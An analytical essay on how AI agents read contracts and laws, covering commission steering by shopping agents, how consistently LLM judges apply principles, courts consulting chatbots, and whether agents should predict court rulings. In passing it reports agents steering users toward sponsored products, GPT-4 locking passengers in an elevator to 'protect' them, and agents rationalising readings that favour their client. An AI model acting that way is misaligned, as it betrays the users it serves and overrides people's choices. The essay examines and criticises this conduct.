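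Two recent experiments by Salvi and colleagues, described in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), come closer to that second problem. The 2,012 participants chose eBooks, some of which the researchers had randomly designated as sponsored. Participants chose sponsored books substantially more often when an AI system actively promoted them in conversation than when the books appeared prominently in ordinary search results. However, when choosing between keeping their book and taking $1, those who had talked to the persuasive system were not significantly less likely to keep the book.

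The second result doesn't show that steering is harmless, because a book can be worth more than a dollar and still be a worse choice than the one next to it. A lack of harm also wouldn't excuse a secret profit, because agency law can make a disloyal agent hand over a hidden commission even if the principal lost nothing.

An agent can also serve its user badly when its operator has no conflict of interest. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports Allouah and colleagues' finding that shopping agents penalise products labelled "Sponsored" but favour those the platform endorses. This puts sellers that label their advertising honestly at a disadvantage and gives platforms that want to sell influence a reason to sell endorsements instead. The hotel's agent should therefore find out how a product got its endorsement before giving that endorsement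 any weight.

There is much less evidence about whether agents keep secrets and tell the truth when they negotiate, and *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* argues that researchers have neglected the conflict between loyalty and helpfulness. Tools for auditing commissions are also at an early stage. *TourMart* (2026), which is designed to detect commission steering by AI travel agents, covers only the Qwen and Llama model families and leaves tests with human participants for later. An operator can run a simple test by giving its agent the same order twice, offering a commission only the second time, and comparing what the agent buys.

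Even that test would miss some steering if it looked only at the final choice. *Generative AI Advertising* points out that an answer can be accurate, balanced and unbiased and still direct the user towards whatever pays best. The search company Perplexity tried "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions" but has reportedly phased them out. Suppose the hotel's agent asks the owner whether she would like a five-year service plan, which earns the operator a commission, but never asks how quiet the rooms need to be. A rule of honesty wouldn't catch this, because the agent has told no lies. A duty of loyalty would require the operator to explain why the agent asked about the plan and not about the noise.

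## How consistently do language models read the same rule?

Suppose the supplier promised to deliver the air conditioners "promptly", and they arrive after 12 days. The hotel's owner asks her agent whether the supplier broke its promise, and the agent says yes. If she asks again an hour later and it says no, she has learned very little about her contract.

Consistency can mean several things. A model can give the same answer when someone repeats a question exactly or rewords it without changing its meaning. Different models can agree with one another. A model can also agree with competent human readers, who would be merchants or lawyers for a sales contract and ordinary speakers for a notice in a park.

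The owner mainly needs the model to agree with competent readers, and the other kinds of consistency can't guarantee that. A model that said "yes" to everything would pass any test of repetition. An answer that also stays the same when the question is reworded may still be wrong, and several models may give the same wrong answer because they learned from much the same text. Inconsistency is more informative, because if a model answers the same question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, half its answers are wrong unless the question has no right answer.

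### Five judges and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models disagree about a rule. It used 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a list of principles for training its model Claude. In this kind of training, a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and developers use those judgments to train the final system. If that model reads a principle inconsistently, the final system learns from the errors.

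He and colleagues turned each principle into a command, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." They had five models judge whether the chatbot had complied in 5,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The five were open models from 2024 and early 2025: two versions each of Qwen and Gemma, and Llama 3.3.

To measure disagreement, they used Shannon entropy. If p is the share of judges who say that an answer complies, the entropy in bits is

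H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 0 when the judges split 5–0, about 0.72 bits when they split 4–1, and about 0.97 bits when they split 3–2 (−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4). The maximum is 1 bit, for an even split. H doesn't depend on which side is right, so five judges who all make the same mistake also score 0.

On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations tested (apparently a subset of 1,000). The share was above 85% for two rules, one about recognising a right to equality and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit.

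These figures make the disagreement sound worse than it is, because a single dissenter is enough to prevent agreement. If each judge departed from a shared reading in just 13% of conversations, independently of the others, the five would fail to all agree about half the time. Many conversations probably also had nothing to do with the rule. Asked whether a recipe for lentil soup "indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit", one judge may say no because the recipe expresses no such desire, and another may say yes because nothing in it is bad for humanity. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about whether an answer complies with a rule that has no bearing on it.

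He and colleagues also tested whether the models tend to read rules broadly or narrowly. Each model judged the conversations when told to read the rules broadly, when told to read them narrowly, and when given neither instruction. Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which verdict the model had reached without them. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, although most of them read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly.

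The researchers treat a broad reading as a counterpart of purposivism, so this result seems to conflict with Nunes and colleagues' finding that a rule's wording affects models more than its purpose does. The results may differ because "minimize existential risks for humanity" gives a model much less definite wording to follow than "No dogs" does.

Broad readings can have alarming results. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4, a model from 2023, operates an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A passenger tells GPT-4 that the city is under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple insist on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locks them in the elevator to keep them safe. Told later that some time has passed, it lets them out, reasoning that more confinement could do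 more harm than good. The law stayed the same, but GPT-4 first read "harm" as mainly infection and later included being stuck in an elevator. This was one conversation with an old model, so we can't tell from it how often such things happen.

### Two ways to produce agreement

The researchers then tried to reduce the disagreement by telling the judges how to interpret the rules. They wrote 12 strategies based on legal practice, one narrow, one broad and ten modelled on particular canons. For the five rules that had divided the judges most, they gave all five judges the same strategy and measured entropy over the 5,000 conversations. For every rule, entropy was highest or nearly the highest when the judges had no strategy. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

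An operator could use this to make its agents more predictable, but it would still have to choose the strategy, and entropy gives no reason to prefer one strategy over another. If one operator told its agents to read rules narrowly and another told its agents to read them broadly, both could see less disagreement among their own agents while the two groups reached opposite verdicts on the same case.

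He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, applied the 12 strategies in turn, as though it were 12 interpreters. In one version, they kept the draft that produced the least disagreement in each round. In the other, they trained the smaller model with a reward for agreement and a penalty for large edits.

The best revisions reduced the average entropy of each of the five rules tested from between 0.27 and 0.41 bits to below 0.1. For the rule about threats to humanity, it fell from 0.413 to 0.033. Since an 11–1 split has an entropy of 0.414, this is like going from one dissenter in every conversation to one dissenter in every twelve conversations.

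The new wordings help explain the improvement. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the new version said only that it must not "promote or condone" torture. The soup recipe arguably breaks the old rule, since it does nothing to discourage torture, but it plainly complies with the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a chatbot asked for its opinion of torture could stay neutral under the new rule but not the old one, so part of the agreement seems to come from dropping a duty. Two more of the five rules changed in the same way, from a duty to respect something to a ban on violating it. He and colleagues accept that a more consistent rule may not be what the rule-maker intended. Because one model played all 12 interpreters, the experiment also doesn't show that different models would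 agree on the new wording.

### Is a trampoline landscaping?

Models might do better with everyday words than with Anthropic's principles, which are unusually abstract. American courts often give legal words their ordinary meaning, and a few judges have asked chatbots what that meaning is. In Snell v United Specialty Insurance (2024), a contractor who was insured for "landscaping" had installed an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether that was landscaping, and it said yes. He thought models might be informative because they learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing.

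In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein put the judge's questions to ChatGPT-3.5, which answered that the trampoline was not landscaping. The judge's first question asked for a definition of landscaping, and the wording of that definition can vary because chatbots choose their words partly at random. When the definition ended its list of examples with "other features", the chatbot was three times as likely to say yes about the trampoline as no, but it tended to say no when the definition contained the words "ordinary meaning".

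They also retested a divorce case from *Generative Interpretation* (2024), an article in favour of using models to interpret contracts. A prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the date when one spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. In the original test, an OpenAI model gave the word "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" a probability of 0.68%. When Grimmelmann and colleagues gave a later version of the model the same prompt, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". But if the model's sentence began "the date of the" instead of just "the", "second" was five times as likely as "first". When they made the question multiple-choice, the model nearly always picked option A, whichever answer that was.

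Grimmelmann and colleagues call this kind of instability a reliability gap. They distinguish it from an epistemic gap, which remains if a method's results are repeatable but don't measure what people mean by their words. They give the example of surveying breakfast cereal eaters to find the temperature of the sun, which would be a poor method however careful the survey.

Most of their examples use models that are now several years old, and they chose only a few cases. In a larger test, *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in 138 short insurance disputes. Earlier researchers had collected about 30 human answers for each dispute. The team phrased the question in nine ways, for example by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", or by asking whether the model disagreed that the person was covered.

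All nine phrasings of the question produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. Llama-70B's rate of "covered" verdicts moved by about 45 percentage points when the question changed from "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered". Some of the phrasings, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered, would confuse people too. Even without the four most troublesome phrasings, the verdicts were unanimous in only a third of cases.

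The models varied widely around this average. The researchers chose mostly models with little training beyond predicting text, because the judge's argument was about the value of the text models are trained on. Three of these models gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when asked the plainest question. GPT-4, the most heavily trained model, gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the disputes.

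GPT-4 also matched people best, but only moderately well. Its probabilities predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of disputes when the researchers used the cut-off that best fit the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one dispute, a policy covered damage caused by a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". An artist filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint ruined her walls. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered this, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered".

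Later results suggest that newer models have improved more at handling rewording than at agreeing with people. Purushothama and colleagues report that Petersen and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-5 and found it relatively robust to rewording when it used extended reasoning, though its answers still didn't match people's well. Purushothama and colleagues also report that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found commercial reasoning models' answers significantly unstable when the identical question was repeated, although those questions were about who should win a whole case.

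### Compared with what?

Defenders of the practice reply that people are inconsistent too. Arbel and Hoffman (*Generative Gap Filling*, 2026) point out that human respondents varied more than the models did in a leading sceptical study by Jonathan Choi. Purushothama and colleagues describe a similar defence by Martínez, who found that GPT-4 agreed with most lay people on 78% of questions from decided cases, and argued that models can track the lay consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues answer that a judge should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when.

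The defence is stronger for a purchasing agent than for a judge. A judge has briefs from both sides and time to think, so a chatbot's opinion may add little. Without the agent, the hotel would realistically rely on a busy manager who skims the contract.

Arbel and Hoffman, who also wrote *Generative Interpretation*, have since tested whether newer models are right as well as consistent. They hid a clause in a real contract, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose the outcome from four options. Across three contracts, lay people were right 55% of the time, lawyers 59%, and six models 88%. The same models, which included GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 87% on 119 other commercial contracts, most filed in 2026.

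The hidden clause supplies a correct answer, which is a good reply to the claim that nobody can check a model's interpretation. But agreement between models can be misleading. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and on two of them all six chose the same wrong answer. According to a model-assisted check, the hidden clause in each of these five contracts reversed a usual legal or commercial arrangement. One let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without asking the licensor. Overall, the models were right on 94% of clauses that followed the usual arrangement and 60% of those that departed from it.

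Running the models repeatedly didn't help either. In 84 runs on a supply contract for bottles, the models correctly concluded that the buyer had to pay for surplus stock. But all 84 runs were wrong about the price the seller could charge, 81 of them because they chose a price stated prominently elsewhere in the contract. If the hotel has negotiated an unusual term, six models agreeing on the conventional reading gives its owner little assurance that the reading is correct.

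The test also can't measure how well models handle wording that never had a settled meaning, which may be true of "promptly". The parties to these contracts had written an answer, and Arbel and Hoffman hid it.

### What a single answer hides

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe a problem they call ambiguity collapse, in which a model settles on one of several legitimate readings of a term and bypasses the discussion through which people would normally work out its meaning. They use "ambiguity" to include vagueness.

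In the supplier's promise, for example, "promptly" could mean as fast as this supplier can manage, within the usual time for the trade, or soon enough for the hotel to open its new wing. Twelve days might be late only on the last reading. If the agent just reports that the supplier is late, the owner doesn't learn that there were other readings, that the case was close, or that the agent put her opening date ahead of the supplier's normal schedule, which is a judgment about whose interests count. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "normative smuggling" when a model replaces the user's reasons with its own criteria and presents the result as neutral. If the owner cancels the order because of the report, she may break the contract herself.

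A human adviser can be overconfident in the same way, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are a special concern because they are cheap enough to consult about everything, so any habit of interpretation spreads widely. People also tend to take a model's polished answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable author to challenge and no way to appeal. In 2023, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. A librarian who removed a book could have told a parent how she understood the phrase.

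Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose a reading to be useful. If the units had arrived after five months, they would be late on every plausible reading, and the owner would only need to be told that they were late. The other readings matter when knowing about them would change what she does.

An operator can look for such cases by asking several models the question in several wordings. If the answers differ, the agent shouldn't present any of them as settled. Even if they agree, the term may still be open, because the models may share a tendency to read it one way. Patel and colleagues found that models' estimates of reasonable amounts were usually closer together than people's. When a contract names a panel of models to resolve disputes, Arbel and Hoffman would treat disagreement as a reason for closer scrutiny, and unanimity as weighty but not decisive where the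 terms are unconventional.

### Terms left open on purpose

It is easy to reduce disagreement between models by making a rule more precise, if changing what the rule says doesn't matter. Models would agree almost perfectly about a rule that every delivery must arrive within ten days. But the hotel and its supplier wrote "promptly", perhaps because neither could predict shipping times, or because they couldn't agree on a number and wanted to sign anyway. Legislators do this too, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a statute with several possible meanings can attract votes from people who each prefer a different one.

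It therefore matters who does the rewriting. Anthropic may sharpen its own principles, and the hotel and the supplier may amend their contract together. He et al. compare their rewriting method to an agency issuing detailed regulations under a vague statute, but the agency has legal authority to do that. An operator can make its agents behave alike by telling them to treat delivery within ten days as prompt. However, this would be the operator's policy and not the parties' agreement, and a supplier who delivered on day 11 might still have complied with the contract.

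Some also argue that open wording makes people behave better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's example of streets with fewer signs and markings, where drivers may slow down because they have to watch one another. This probably doesn't carry over to software, because a model given the word "promptly" may just produce the most familiar reading without looking more closely at the situation.

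Suppliers can plan their deliveries better if agents read "promptly" in a predictable way. That is a good reason to remove variation caused by the order of the options or a chance phrase in an earlier answer. Two hotels with the same contract and the same delivery shouldn't get different advice because one owner typed "late" and the other typed "not prompt". But the same 12 days could be too slow for a hotel that had told the supplier it needed the units for a July heatwave, and prompt for a hotel fitting out a wing that opens in spring.

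## Should an agent use its own reading or predict what a court would decide?

Suppose a hotel's contract for its new wing lets it reject faulty air conditioners "within 30 days of delivery". The units arrive on 1 June, the supplier installs them on 15 June, and on 8 July guests complain that three of them rattle. The hotel is too late if "delivery" means arrival, which was 37 days earlier, but still in time if it means handing over a working unit, which was 23 days earlier. No court in the state has ruled on the question.

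The hotel's agent could work out the best reading itself. It would gather the contract, the sales statute, trade practice and decisions about similar clauses, list the readings the words allow, and choose the one these materials support best. Or it could predict how a competent court would rule. It would identify the court, study how its judges have handled similar disputes, estimate how likely they are to adopt each reading, and act on the most likely one.

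Both methods use much the same materials and will often give the same answer. They give different answers when the agent thinks one reading is right but expects a court to choose another.

### The bad man's question

The classic case for prediction is Oliver Wendell Holmes's *The Path of the Law* (1897). Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, imagined a "bad man" who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics but wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. This man asks what the courts are likely to do, not whether a legal conclusion follows from sound principles. Holmes wrote that "prophecies" of what the courts will do were all he meant by the law. On this view, a duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it.

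Holmes gives an example similar to the supplier's promise to deliver "promptly". Two people sign a contract for a lecture without specifying a date. One thinks the lecture must take place within a week, and the other thinks the lecturer may wait until he is ready. A court holds that the contract means within a reasonable time, which neither of them had in mind. An agent that considered only what the parties intended would have missed this meaning, even though it bound them.

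Holmes also warned that logic alone won't predict a court. He thought that a judgment presented in logical form rests on a choice between competing policies, which the judge may not have put into words or even noticed. A good forecaster therefore has to know what judges care about as well as what they have written.

Holmes asked his audience to take the bad man's viewpoint only while learning what the law is. He didn't recommend being a bad man, and he said that practising law tends to make people good citizens. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, thinks Holmes overstated his point because he liked radical rhetoric. D'Amato (2009), in *Legal Realism Explains Nothing*, argues that people misinterpreted the school of thought that grew out of Holmes's theory, and that a closer look at law as prediction might restrain judges from making law.

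### Hart's objections

H. L. A. Hart thought the prediction theory of law left out most of what people use law for. In *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he remarked that nobody finds it illuminating to define medicine as a prediction of what doctors will do.

His arguments come later, in the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*. Suppose a man has a duty to report for military service but has fled the country or bribed the court, so there is no chance that anyone will punish him. We can say without contradiction that he still has the duty. That would be a contradiction if "he has a duty" meant "he will probably suffer if he disobeys". Hart's more fundamental objection is that breaking a rule gives the court its reason for punishing, as well as making punishment likely.

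The problem with treating law as a prediction of what courts will decide is easiest to see from the judge's position. John Finnis quotes Hart's remark that a judge who calls a rule valid is giving part of the reason for her decision, not predicting it. *Legal realism*, a set of Pomona College course notes, argues that a judge who wonders what the law is can hardly be asking for a forecast of her own ruling. She might be trying to predict a higher court's ruling, but the highest court has no court above it.

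Hart also complained that the theory covers only people who want to avoid sanctions and leaves out the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells him what that is. Hart contrasted the bad man's attitude with the "internal point of view". According to Scott Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), someone takes this point of view if he is disposed to follow a rule and to criticise people, himself included, for breaking it. He needn't morally approve of the rule or feel any particular pressure, so even a judge who applies the law only to collect her salary can take it.

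### When the predictor is not a judge

The objection about judges mostly doesn't apply to AI agents. The hotel's agent won't decide the case, so it can predict the court's ruling without predicting its own. But the problem returns if courts start to consult the same model, or if a contract names a panel of models to resolve disputes, because the agent would then be partly predicting its own output. More generally, prediction works only if someone is interpreting the law without relying on predictions of how others will interpret it.

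The objection about guidance applies more to the agent's aim than to its method. *Law-Following AI* likens its lawbreaking "AI henchmen" to Holmes's bad man and suggests designing agents to behave like someone who takes the internal point of view. Shapiro describes that attitude as a disposition, so a designer can aim for it without settling whether software has beliefs or feelings. Such an agent resembles the puzzled man. He may sensibly ask what a court would decide, because he treats the answer as evidence of what he has to do, and he goes wrong only if he starts asking whether he would get caught.

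Designers can't avoid Hart's objection about the bribed court. An agent that predicts what will actually happen to its principal will count bribery, lost documents and lazy prosecutors in the principal's favour. The prediction has to leave these out, so the agent needs some idea of which causes of a judgment bear on what the law is.

### Unorthodox readings and imaginary courts

*Law-Following AI* discusses both methods as ways for an agent to decide whether an act would be illegal. The main concern it raises about an agent's own reading is that careful reasoning might lead to radically unorthodox conclusions, and agents ready to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order.

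Suppose an agent that runs payrolls convinces itself, through a clever argument, that wages aren't "income". A human accountant with this theory would cause trouble for a few clients until a court corrected her, but the agent might stop withholding tax for 10,000 companies at once. The agent might be right, since Dworkin thought a legal question could have a right answer that nobody can prove, but those companies would still be relying on a reading that no official shares. *Law-Following AI* adds that in other cases the agent may conclude that the law has no answer, and then its own reading gives it nothing to act on.

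Predicting a court's decision ties the agent to a human institution with the authority to settle the question. But this works badly for rules that courts rarely get to apply, including many that bind the executive branch of government. The US War Powers Resolution, for example, limits how long a president may keep forces in "hostilities" without approval from Congress. Courts have usually dismissed lawsuits about it without deciding what the word covers. An agent advising a defence ministry could try to predict how a court would rule if it agreed to decide the question, but it would have few decisions to base the prediction on, so it would really be presenting its own interpretation as the court's.

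The hotel's dispute is different because courts decide plenty of disputes about late rejection. The agent can therefore estimate how a court would rule, even though three air conditioners at $700 each are hardly worth a lawsuit.

*Law-Following AI* also asks what the agent may assume about its own power to influence the outcome. It shouldn't count on bribing or intimidating judges or jurors, hiding evidence, committing perjury or persuading the president to grant a pardon. The last item is revealing, because a pardon is legal. So the test can't be whether the means are lawful. A pardon spares the offender the punishment, but it doesn't show that the act was permitted. The same reasoning rules out the chance that the supplier won't bother to sue over $2,100. The agent should therefore estimate

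P(the court adopts a reading, given that the dispute reaches it, the judges are honest and they know the relevant facts)

### The Erie guess

*Law-Following AI* models this kind of prediction on the practice of American federal courts. When these courts hear disputes between citizens of different states, they have to apply state law. If the state's courts haven't settled the point, the federal court makes an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. It looks at that court's related decisions, rulings by lower courts in the state and how other states have dealt with the question. A federal judge has to give the answer she expects from the state court even if she would prefer another, but she may not base her guess on a belief that the swing justice takes bribes.

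The name comes from Erie Railroad v Tompkins (1938). Before then, federal judges could follow their own view of the general common law on many questions. In a 1928 case, a Kentucky taxi company had an exclusive contract with a railway that Kentucky's courts would have refused to enforce. Its owners re-formed the company in Tennessee so that they could sue in federal court, and they won. The Erie decision ended this freedom. Agents that each followed their own reading could cause similar trouble, since a supplier's rights would depend on which company's model the buyer used.

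An agent making an Erie guess also needs a rule for facts that help predict how judges will decide but aren't legal reasons. It should clearly ignore a bribe. It is harder to say whether it should consider that the state's highest court usually sticks closely to a contract's wording, or that one of its judges dislikes hotel chains. One workable test is whether a lawyer could put the fact in a brief to that court. Under this test, the agent could consider the court's approach to contracts but not the judge's dislike of hotel chains.

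Judges' mistakes raise the same problem. If judges in some county regularly miscount days, a bad man would rely on it, but an agent predicting what a "competent court" would decide should not. However, as the agent corrects more errors, its forecast depends more on its own idea of good legal reasoning and less on how real judges decide. It seems best to correct only errors the judges would admit if someone pointed them out, such as a wrong date. If the agent merely finds their reading of "delivery" unpersuasive, it should still predict that reading.

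### Thirty days from when?

Suppose the agent is 80% confident that the hotel can still reject the three units. It reasons that the 30 days exist so that the buyer can test the equipment, and the buyer can't test an air conditioner that is still in its box. But the state's courts usually give commercial words their ordinary meaning, so the agent estimates a 70% chance that a court would disagree and count the 30 days from arrival.

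If the hotel rejects the units in time, it gets back $2,100. If it is too late, it has to keep them, though it can still claim compensation for the defect. The methods lead to different actions:

| Method | Support for "delivery includes installation" | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Own reading | 80% | Rejects the units |
| Prediction | 30% | Keeps them and claims compensation |
| Average of the two | 55% | Rejects the units, narrowly |
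| Prediction first, own reading reported | 30%, with the 80% disclosed | Prepares the compensation claim and tells the owner she has an argument for rejection |

The result of averaging the two percentages depends on their weights. If w is the weight on the prediction, the agent rejects the units when 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w is greater than 0.5, which happens when w is below 0.6. Nothing in the contract or the law gives the right value of w. The average also combines two different things, the agent's confidence that a reading is correct (80%) and the chance that a court would adopt it (30%). If Hart is right that such cases call for a choice, there may be no correct reading for the agent to be confident about.

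The last method avoids this problem by using the two numbers for different purposes. The agent follows the prediction when it acts on its own initiative, and offers its own reading to the owner as advice. She may decide that $2,100 is worth disputing, and she can do so openly, for example by paying under protest and suing to recover the money. This also leaves room for the law to change, because courts might never hear the case for the other reading if every agent quietly followed the 70% reading. How to estimate the chance of being wrong is a separate question from how large a chance an agent may accept, especially when the law forbids something outright.

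All of these figures assume a particular court. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a local trial judge would rule that the clock starts on arrival, but only a 45% chance that the state's highest court would, because it has lately paid more attention to the purpose of commercial terms. The bad man would use the 70%, because nobody appeals over $2,100. An agent making an Erie guess would use the 45%, because the highest court has the last word on state law, and so it would reject the units after all.

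The answer can also change if the dispute could be heard in a second state. If the supplier's home courts have a 40% chance of choosing arrival and the dispute is equally likely to be heard in either state's trial courts, the combined chance is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%. That calculation makes the law depend on which court hears the case. The agent should first work out which state's law governs the contract, since courts in both states may have to apply the same one.

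Kolt and colleagues list several jurisdictions whose law an AI system might follow, including the place where it operates, the location of its servers, the home of its developer, deployer or user, and the place where its actions affect people. They also note that an agreement may specify the jurisdiction, and that it is unsettled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose it. For a sale of air conditioners, the contract's choice of law is the natural place to start. Server location would be a poor guide, because the hotel's right to reject a noisy unit shouldn't change when a cloud provider moves its computers from Ohio to Oregon. An agent that may choose among jurisdictions also has an obvious incentive to pick the one whose courts favour its principal.

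### How well can models forecast judges?

An agent that predicts court decisions will follow the courts' reading of the law only if its predictions are accurate. O'Keefe and colleagues call judgment prediction a crucial task for law-following AI, but tests of it can easily be flawed.

A model may already have read about the outcome of the case it is asked to predict. This seems to be why the models in Zheng and colleagues' experiment did so badly on dissenting judges. If the test contained equal numbers of majority and dissenting judges, the results imply an accuracy of about 83% for judges in the majority. A researcher who tested only those judges might have reported this as strong forecasting. Using cases decided after a model's training ended removes this problem, provided the model can't search the web for the result.

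The description of a case can also reveal the outcome. Judges write their account of the facts after making up their minds, so a judge ruling for the supplier may stress how long the hotel waited. A fair test would use documents from before the decision, such as the complaint and both sides' briefs. O'Keefe and colleagues add that judicial opinions often deliberately omit parts of the reasoning that produced them. This would make it hard to learn from opinions alone the considerations that Holmes thought judges left unspoken. Decided cases are also unrepresentative of disputes in general, because parties tend to settle when the result is obvious.

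A model that knows the law very well may still be bad at predicting what courts will decide. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-5 reached the accepted outcome every time, but the federal judges did so only about half the time, so its answers would have predicted theirs about as well as a coin toss. A good forecaster would also have needed to know the judges' habits. Courts may be more predictable in ordinary cases than in this one invented case, but a model that finds the best reading won't necessarily predict their decisions well.

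For the hotel's agent, calibration matters as much as accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. An agent that always puts 70% on its favoured outcome scores 0.21 if it is right 70% of the time. If it is right only 55% of the time, it scores 0.27, which is worse than always answering 50%.

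None of the experiments described so far measured how well calibrated models are on real cases decided after their training. The hotel's owner therefore can't learn from them whether outcomes the agent rates as 70% likely happen 70% of the time or 55%. An operator could find out by having its agent record forecasts on pending cases and scoring them once the courts rule. Rulings on a phrase as narrow as "within 30 days of delivery" will be too rare to score separately, so the operator would have to group commercial disputes together and accept a rougher estimate.

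### Good faith or a good excuse?

Whichever method an agent uses, its principal usually prefers one answer. *Law-Following AI* says we need some way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable reading or merely rationalising, but it leaves open how to do this. Judging the quality of the argument won't be enough, since a capable model can argue respectably for either reading of "delivery".

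A better test is to give the agent the same contract and facts, but tell it that it works for the supplier instead of the hotel. Suppose the agent decides that "delivery" includes installation in 90 out of 100 runs for the hotel and in 40 out of 100 for the supplier. Only the client has changed, so most of the 50-point difference must come from that. The operator should run this test on predictions too, because an agent can favor its client by adjusting a probability or choosing which court to predict just as easily as by stretching the meaning of a word.

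The operator can also check whether the agent's stated reasons affected its answer. If the agent says it relied on a clause requiring the supplier to test each unit after installation, the operator can delete that clause and ask again. If the answer and the agent's confidence stay the same, the clause probably wasn't the reason. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a technique that would make such checks easier by representing a legal argument as a graph of claims and the links between them. Researchers have applied it to US trade secret law and the ownership of wild animals, among other subjects. An auditor can use the graph to see which premises each conclusion depends on, although the model could have produced the graph afterwards to rationalise its answer.

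An agent could pass both tests and still be wrong. For example, a model that always favours buyers, whoever its client is, may interpret rules in good faith but does so badly. Only comparing its readings with decided cases or with those of competent lawyers would reveal the bias.

One-sided argument is sometimes appropriate. If the owner decides to fight for her $2,100, she wants the agent to make the best honest case for rejection, as a lawyer would. The argument becomes a problem when the agent uses it to decide what the hotel may do. An operator can reduce this risk by making the agent record its reading and its forecast before anyone asks it to argue, and by showing the owner that record alongside the argument.

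## How much weight should an agent give to the readings of operators, regulators and courts?

Suppose the hotel keeps its three rattling air conditioners, and its handyman offers to tighten their mountings. An invented federal statute allows only licensed technicians to "service" equipment that contains refrigerant. The hotel's agent reads "service" as work that could release the refrigerant, so it thinks the handyman may go ahead. Then it finds a page on the regulator's website that lists tightening a mounting as service. But the operator has instructed the agent, as a standing rule, to treat all repairs by a hotel's own staff as exempt.

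When nobody has ruled on a question, an agent has to rely on its own reading or predict what a court would decide. Here two others have already answered, and the agent has to decide how much weight to give each answer.

### Knowledge and authority

Deference means giving an interpretation weight because of who gave it, in addition to the weight its reasons carry. One reason to defer is that the interpreter may know more. A regulator's engineers may have seen dozens of pipes crack after somebody tightened a mounting, which the agent can't learn from the statute. The other reason is that the interpreter may have the authority to settle the matter, as a football referee's decision counts even if everyone watching the replay can see that it was wrong.

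The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained authority with the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. Arbitration would be pointless if each of them obeyed the decision only when he independently agreed with it, so the decision has to replace their own weighing of the arguments. Someone who hears an expert's opinion, by contrast, adds it to the other evidence and may still reach the opposite conclusion.

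The difference matters most when the agent reasons better than whoever gave the interpretation. Suppose "service" has only two possible readings. On questions like this, the agent picks the right reading 90% of the time and the regulator 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, either the agent is right and the regulator wrong (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) or the reverse (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The agent's chance of being right is therefore 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. It should become less confident but keep its view. If the agent improved to 98%, its chance of being right in a disagreement would be about 92%, and the regulator's opinion would hardly matter. (The agent's 90% may of course be its own flattering estimate.)

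Authority doesn't shrink in this way as agents improve. On Good Friday in 1963, civil rights campaigners marched through Birmingham, Alabama, without the permit required by a city ordinance and in defiance of a state court injunction that largely repeated the ordinance. In *Walker v. Birmingham* (1967), the US Supreme Court upheld the punishment of marchers who defied the injunction, because they should have asked a court to lift it first. Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), it overturned a leader's conviction under the ordinance, because the ordinance gave officials too much discretion over who could march. The marchers could therefore defend themselves by showing that the ordinance was invalid, but only against the charge of breaking the ordinance itself. Four justices dissented in *Walker*, and one can think the result unjust while accepting that court orders would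 have little effect if each recipient could first decide whether they were correct.

### Judgments, precedents and remarks

A court's judgment binds the parties to the case. If a judge has ordered the hotel to pay for the three units, the agent should pay, or help the owner appeal and ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime. This holds even if the agent is certain the judge miscounted the days.

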